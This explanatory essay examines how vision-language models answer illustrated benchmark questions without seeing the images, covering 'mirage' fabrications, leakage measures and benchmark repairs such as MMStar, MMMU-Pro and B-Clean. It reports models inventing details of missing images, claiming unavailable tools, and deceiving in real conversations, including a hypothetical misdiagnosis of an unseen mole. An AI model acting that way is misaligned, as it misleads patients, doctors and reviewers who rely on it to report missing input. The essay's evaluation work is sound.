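OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 followed the format rules so strictly that it gave an integer when it should have said that the chart was missing. That accounts for the difference between its two scores, but not for the rise from 34.1% to 54% under the looser rules, and OpenAI says only that the format was part of the cause. GPT-5.1 did equally well under both sets of rules, so a strict format doesn't force a model to make up an answer. The small Qwen model points the same way. An instruction to answer directly doubled its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but after TIDE the same instruction raised it only from 13.9% to 15.6%. (The step from 9% to 34% is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have changed the test between August and December.)

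Over the same period, the rate of deception in samples of real conversations fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. A model can evidently become less deceptive overall while getting worse at reporting that an image is missing.

It is hard to say how the newest models behave because the published evidence on them is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the model needs a search tool that isn't available. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention that the tool was missing about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. This is encouraging because a missing tool is quite like a missing image, but as GPT-5.2 showed, progress on one may not extend to the other. GPT-6 Astra also made up details in the no-image runs of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, so mirages haven't disappeared, though these examples don't show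 how common they are.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test for what the company calls input hallucinations. These include claiming to have tools that nobody provided and inventing the content of missing inputs.

### What an honest reply would be

Asadi and colleagues expect a model that wasn't given the image to refuse to answer and ask for it. That is clearly right for the clock puzzle. The model could add a guess, as long as it makes clear that it is guessing.

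Refusing isn't always the best reply, since the text of a geometry question may be enough to solve it. An honest and useful reply would then give the answer, show that it follows from the text, and mention that no drawing arrived, in case the drawing contains something the text doesn't.

By that standard, a right answer can still be a failure. Suppose a patient tries to send a photograph of a mole, the upload fails, and the model replies that the uneven border and dark colour suggest melanoma. If the patient does have melanoma, the diagnosis is correct, but the model would have written much the same about a harmless mole, and the patient has no reason to try again. A doctor who reads the reply later will find a description of a border and colour that no one examined. As *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out, the person or program that checks a model's output often hasn't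 seen its input, and so relies on the model to report when something is missing.

Software around the model can do some of this work. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for reading heart scans that compares each answer with the answers to reworded questions and to the same question without the scan. If the answer stays the same without the scan, the system treats it as suspect. They report that this reduced the system's mirage rate to zero without making its diagnoses less accurate, although the models inside it still produced mirages when used alone. An ordinary program can also check that a file is attached before it sends the question, and can accept "no image" as an answer where it would otherwise require a number. Neither of these precautions would detect that an attached photograph shows the wrong mole.

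## What this does to benchmark scores, and the repairs

Suppose a vision-language model scores 60% on an illustrated exam and 40% with the images removed. One team replaces its language model with a stronger one, producing model L, which scores 70% with the images and 55% without them. Another team keeps the original language model and improves the image encoder, producing model S, which also scores 70% with the images but still 40% without them.

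Models L and S would tie on a leaderboard, and both really are ten points better at the exam than the old model. But only model S seems to have become better at using the images. Of the questions it can't answer from the text, it gets half right (30 of every 60). Model L gets a third right (15 of every 45), the same share as the old model (20 of every 60).

Construct validity is how well a test score measures the ability people say it measures, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. Both models answer 70% of these exam questions, but only model S has support for the claim that it understands images better than the old model. A hospital can't use the 70% score to decide which of the two to buy.

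Progress on video tests may closely resemble model L's. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the questions from three video benchmarks without the videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 52.7% of VideoMMMU correctly, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.1%. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy without the videos rose by 4.9 and 2.8 points. They found that the accuracy gained by adding the videos often stayed flat or fell from one model to the next. However, a flat gain doesn't prove that the models' vision hasn't improved. Model L's image gain fell from 20 points to 15 although it saw as well as before, because it could already answer more of the questions from the text alone.

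### MMStar and its leakage measure

An obvious repair is to remove the questions that models can answer from text alone. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) did this to build MMStar. The researchers pooled 22,401 questions from six benchmarks, including MMMU and AI2D. Some questions gave away their own answers, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Eight language models tried every question using only its text, and the researchers kept those that at most two models got right. That left 11,607 questions, from which three experts picked 1,500 that seemed to need their images.

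The filter removed 48% of the questions, and some of those must have been good ones. If eight models guess at random on a four-option question, three or more of them will be right about 32% of the time.

On the finished test, 22 language models scored between 7 and 26% without the images, compared with 24.6% for guessing. Eight of those models had done the filtering, so their low scores were a result of it. But the other 14 also did no better than guessing, nor did the small model that Brown and colleagues later tried.

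MMStar came with a measure of contamination called multi-modal leakage:

- leakage = accuracy of the vision-language model without images − accuracy of the language model inside it before it learned to take images

Leakage is a multimodal model's score without the images minus the score of its original language model, with negative values counted as zero. Both models receive only text, so any extra accuracy must come from the training in between, which may have included test questions. For example, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without the images and its original language model scored 25.7%, so the leakage is 17.9 points. Adding the images raised Sphinx-X-MoE's score by only 1.2 points.

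But this training also teaches a model to answer in the expected format. With two solved examples in its prompt, the original language model scored 35.1% on MMMU, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. Monkey-Chat had the highest leakage on MMStar, 17.6 points, but its score without images was 24.8%, about what guessing would give. Its original language model got 7.2%, presumably because it often gave no usable answer. So the whole 17.6-point gap may come from Monkey-Chat guessing where the original model failed to, even if no questions leaked.

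Refusals distort image gain in the same way, and can make two models' abilities look more different than they are. GPT-4V and InternLM-XComposer2 scored 57.1% and 55.4% on MMStar, with image gains of 43.6 and 28.1 points. But GPT-4V scored only 13.5% without the images. If it had guessed at random instead, its gain would have been about 32.5 points, and most of the difference between the two gains would have disappeared.

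GPT-4V's score rose from 46.1% to 57.1% when it received the same questions and options with higher-resolution pictures, which is better evidence that it used the pictures.

### MMMU-Pro's three steps

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, repaired MMMU, the illustrated university questions, in three steps:

1. **Filtering.** Four language models answered each question ten times without its image. The researchers dropped a question if at least three of the four were right more than five times. They drew 1,800 questions at random from the rest.
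2. **More options.** Experts, with help from GPT-4o, raised the usual number of options from four to ten. They also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images.
3. **Screenshots.** People photographed or captured each question on a screen, so that the model receives the question, options and figure as a single picture.

Repeating each question ten times makes this filter much less prone to luck than MMStar's. A random guesser with four options has only about a 2% chance of being right more than five times out of ten.

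The results for three models of the time, all with images, were:

| Model | MMMU | Filtered, 4 options | Filtered, 10 options | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score the most, and fewer lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. Corrected for guessing, its score still falls from 53% to 47%. Some of the new options are close to the right answer, which makes a question harder whether or not answering it requires the figure.

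Yue and colleagues take the drops as a sign that MMMU-Pro has reduced shortcuts and guessing. Scores with images can't show that, but the researchers also found that text-only models did much worse after the first two steps. This protection didn't last long. As reported earlier, newer models get roughly 42 to 50% of MMMU-Pro right without the images, depending partly on the number of options.

One of the paper's sample questions suggests why. It gives the length and stiffness of a copper bar, the twisting force on it, and the largest stress and twist allowed, and asks for the minimum diameter. The text supplies every number needed, and two textbook formulas lead to the answer, 35.7 mm. The experts raised the number of options from three to nine, but that doesn't stop a model that can do the calculation. The question may have got through the filter because the models of 2024 made arithmetic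 mistakes. A filter like this removes only the questions its own models can answer, so later models can answer some of those it leaves in.

The screenshots don't solve this problem. An ordinary no-image test is impossible because deleting the screenshot would also delete the question, but a model that can read the words in the screenshot can still calculate the diameter of the bar without using the figure. LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 14 points at this step, perhaps mostly because it was poor at reading text in photographs, which is a different visual skill from understanding a diagram.

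### Writing new questions for old pictures

Designers can also keep the pictures and replace the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* used 540 images with their original questions from 21 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. It based three on the original question or a set of simpler questions, and wrote the fourth from the image alone, with instructions not to describe the image in the question.

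Six open models took the test with and without the images. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | Original questions, with → without image | Questions written from the image alone, with → without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% → 8.7% | 42.0% → 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% → 6.7% | 15.9% → 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% → 5.2% | 10.0% → 3.0% |

Without the images, the six models scored only 5 to 9% on the original questions, and accuracy was also very low on the new ones. With the images, the new questions were much harder than the originals. Visual dependence was lower on the new questions for five of the six models, falling from 0.90 to 0.70 for Phi-4 Multimodal. The rewriting therefore seems to have made the questions harder without making them more dependent on the image.

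Models scored only 5 to 9% on the original questions without the images. This is odd because some of the questions came from AI2D, where other models averaged 66.7% without the diagrams. The format may explain the difference. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the models that scored 5 to 9% either had no options for most questions or often declined to answer. If they had no options, removing the options may have lowered scores more than any rewriting did.

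Human reviewers also had to correct 43% of Gemini's answers to the new questions it wrote from the image alone, and 12 to 22% of its answers to the other new questions. The six models that took the no-image test are small, with at most about 11 billion parameters. The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only with the images, so it isn't known how much they could work out from the text alone.

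### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues train a text-only model on most of a benchmark's questions and answers and test it on the rest. This gives a score for the whole benchmark and one for each question, such as the probability the model assigns to the right option. A designer can therefore see which questions the model can answer from the text alone. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, the test of spatial judgement in videos of rooms.

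The designer then has to decide what to do about those questions. Brown and colleagues made a cleaned version of VSI-Bench with handwritten rules, which look at things like how close an object is to the typical size for its kind. The rules removed 2,768 questions, or 54%. The researchers also removed 54% at random for comparison, a control that most of these repairs lack. They used the model that they had trained on 10,000 similar questions:

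| Version | With video | Without video | Gain from video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| Cleaned | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 points |
| 54% removed at random | – | – | 12.4 points |

Removing questions at random left the gain unchanged, so the choice of questions matters. Before the extra training, cleaning barely changed the same model's gain (10.8 and 11.0 points). This makes sense if the rules mainly remove patterns that a model has to learn first.

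On MMMU, where the training revealed few such patterns, removing the 100 most suspicious questions had no more effect than removing 100 at random. Deleting questions doesn't work well for a benchmark whose answers come mostly from general knowledge, unless the designer deletes a great many.

Cleaning also changed what VSI-Bench tests. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The researchers therefore don't offer the cleaned version as a replacement. They also haven't repeated the training test on it, so it may contain new patterns.

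### Filtering the training data as well

Models may learn to rely on text because their training questions reward it. Zhang and colleagues examined Video-R1-260K, a set of about 263,000 video and image questions used in the later stages of training. One question asks in which direction a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options include into the sink, onto the floor and into the wok. A model can choose "into the wok" and be rewarded without using any visual input.

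GPT-5 Mini answered 30.9% of the questions correctly from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues deleted those and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710. These are average scores on the three video benchmarks, with 64 frames from each video:

| Extra training | All questions | Questions GPT-5 Mini couldn't answer from text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| All the data | 53.3% | 42.9% |
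| Filtered data | 59.5% | 47.9% |

The paper emphasises a gain of up to 6.2 points from training on filtered data rather than all the data. The gain over no extra training is 2.3 points, or 1.6 on the questions that need the video.

It is also unclear how much of the 6.2 points is due to the filter. The figures for "all the data" come from Video-R1, an earlier model whose developers first gave it a round of supervised training. A supervised version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.1%, which is also worse than no extra training, so the supervised round may have caused part of Video-R1's drop. The filter must also have removed some good questions that GPT-5 Mini answered correctly by luck. Training the model in the same way on a random 69% of the data would show whether the choice of questions matters.

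### B-Clean and lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean, which anyone comparing models can apply to an existing benchmark. Each of the models answers every question without its image. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right, and compare the models, with images, on what is left. They tried this with three models:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
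|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

About three quarters of each benchmark was removed, and the ranking changed on two of the three. Asadi and colleagues consider this consistent with text having inflated the original rankings.

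The changes in ranking are small. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and the other two models swapped places on two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 and finished about five questions ahead out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished about ten ahead out of 514. Margins this small could easily be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why GPT-5.1 lost its original eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro.

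A bigger problem is that one lucky guess is enough to delete a question. Suppose every question needs its image and three models guess independently at random. The chance that at least one of them is right is:

- with four options: 1 − 0.75³ = 58%
- with five options: 1 − 0.8³ = 49%

Lucky guesses alone would therefore lead B-Clean to delete about half of a flawless benchmark. With ten models, it would delete 94% of the four-option questions. Asadi and colleagues say a high deletion rate doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is bad, but they attribute it to causes such as leaked data and hidden patterns and don't account for luck.

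The results on MicroVQA, the test with microscope images, suggest that luck played a large part. Without the images, the three models got 43.8, 44.9 and 32.1% of the questions right. B-Clean deleted 77% of the questions, close to the 79% it would have deleted if the models' successes had been unrelated. If the models had all relied on the same cues, they would mostly have been right on the same questions, and B-Clean would have deleted little more than 45%.

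Many of the deleted questions did test whether a model could use the image. GPT-5.1 got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with the images and 456 without them, so there must be at least 185 that it got right only with the image. Only 37 of those are still in the cleaned test. B-Clean deleted the other 148 or more because one of the Gemini models had got them right without the image.

Those 37 right answers out of 240 give GPT-5.1 its score of 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A model that simply couldn't make out the images should do about as well as a guesser. To do worse, it has to be drawn towards wrong answers, and B-Clean selects for questions where that happens. It keeps a question only if all three models got it wrong from the text, so it tends to keep questions whose wording is misleading. If GPT-5.1 sometimes gives the same answer with the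 image as without it, that answer is bound to be wrong here. A model that ignored every image and always repeated itself would score zero on the cleaned test, even if it had scored 50% on the original. (A score as low as GPT-5.1's would happen by luck about one time in twenty, so this is a sign and not a proof.)

The cleaned test therefore measures reasonably well whether a model can answer correctly despite misleading text, but it isn't a neutral test of visual ability. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute, or comparing them with those of models not used in the cleaning.

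Models can guess correctly by luck, so in their audit of 18 benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues first removed only the questions that models usually got right without the image. They then removed questions that nearly every model got right with the image, and 1,569 that had wrong answers, were ambiguous or were hard to mark reliably. This left 7,262 of the 23,250 questions, and only 15.7% of those from MMMU.

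The average score of 27 models fell by 20 points, partly because the easiest questions had been removed. The models' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, and 21 models moved by one place at most. This doesn't contradict the B-Clean result, because the order of 27 models of very different strength is less easily disturbed than the order of three strong ones. But it suggests that text cues can raise scores a great deal without much effect on how models rank.

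### When using the text is no fault

Real tasks mix words and pictures. For example, it is accepted practice for a radiologist to read the patient's history before looking at the scan. One could argue that a model that gets the right diagnosis from the history is doing its job, and that a test without useful text would be unrealistic.

Asadi and colleagues reply that these benchmarks are designed specifically to measure visual understanding. That is a fair answer to a developer who presents the score as a measure of visual understanding, but not to one who only wants to know whether the model is useful.

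A test score is a better guide to a model's usefulness when the model relies on text that users would also supply. Users would supply a patient's history, so a model that relies on it should do about as well in a clinic as on the test. They usually wouldn't supply a list of five options that is certain to include the right answer, or make the right option longer as question writers tend to, so a model that relies on the options will do worse in a clinic than on the test.

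Even when a test uses real patient histories, a high score can hide a model's failure to use the scans. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients with a certain history have pneumonia and the other ten have something rarer. A model that ignores the scans and always answers "pneumonia" will score 90%, but the doctors ordered the scans largely because of the other ten. A test for clinical use should keep the histories and report the score on the rarer cases separately.

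### What a score can support, and what to print beside it

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model is good at illustrated questions like these | The ordinary score, if users will supply similar text |
| It sees better than the previous version | A higher score with images and an unchanged one without them, or better results when the picture changes and the text doesn't |
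| It reads scans as well as a doctor | Doctors took the same test, and a text-only model trained on similar questions did much worse than they did |

The chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA fails the last of these conditions, since a text-only model beat the radiologists on it.

Asadi and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely test models with each kind of input removed, use private or regularly updated questions, and report the difference between scores with and without images. The difference is useful, but readers also need both scores, because the difference shrinks when a model gets better at language, as with model L, and grows when a model refuses to guess, as with GPT-4V.

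For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, a fuller report might look like this:

| | GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA |
|---|---|
| Right with the images | 61.5% |
| Right without the images, same prompt | 43.8% |
| Random guessing | 20% |
| Number of questions | 1,042 |
| Right only with the image | at least 185 questions |
| Right only without the image | to be added |
| Declined to answer without the image | to be added |

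A developer who has run both tests can fill in the last three rows without running any more. The number of questions the model got right only without the image would show how often adding the image did harm, which can't be worked out from either percentage.

The report should also name the exact version of the test. GPT-4o scored 64.7% on MMMU-Pro with four options and 49.7% with screenshots, a larger gap than the one between many rival models. If someone has filtered the benchmark, readers need to know which models they used, when they did it, and how removing the same number of questions at random affected the scores.
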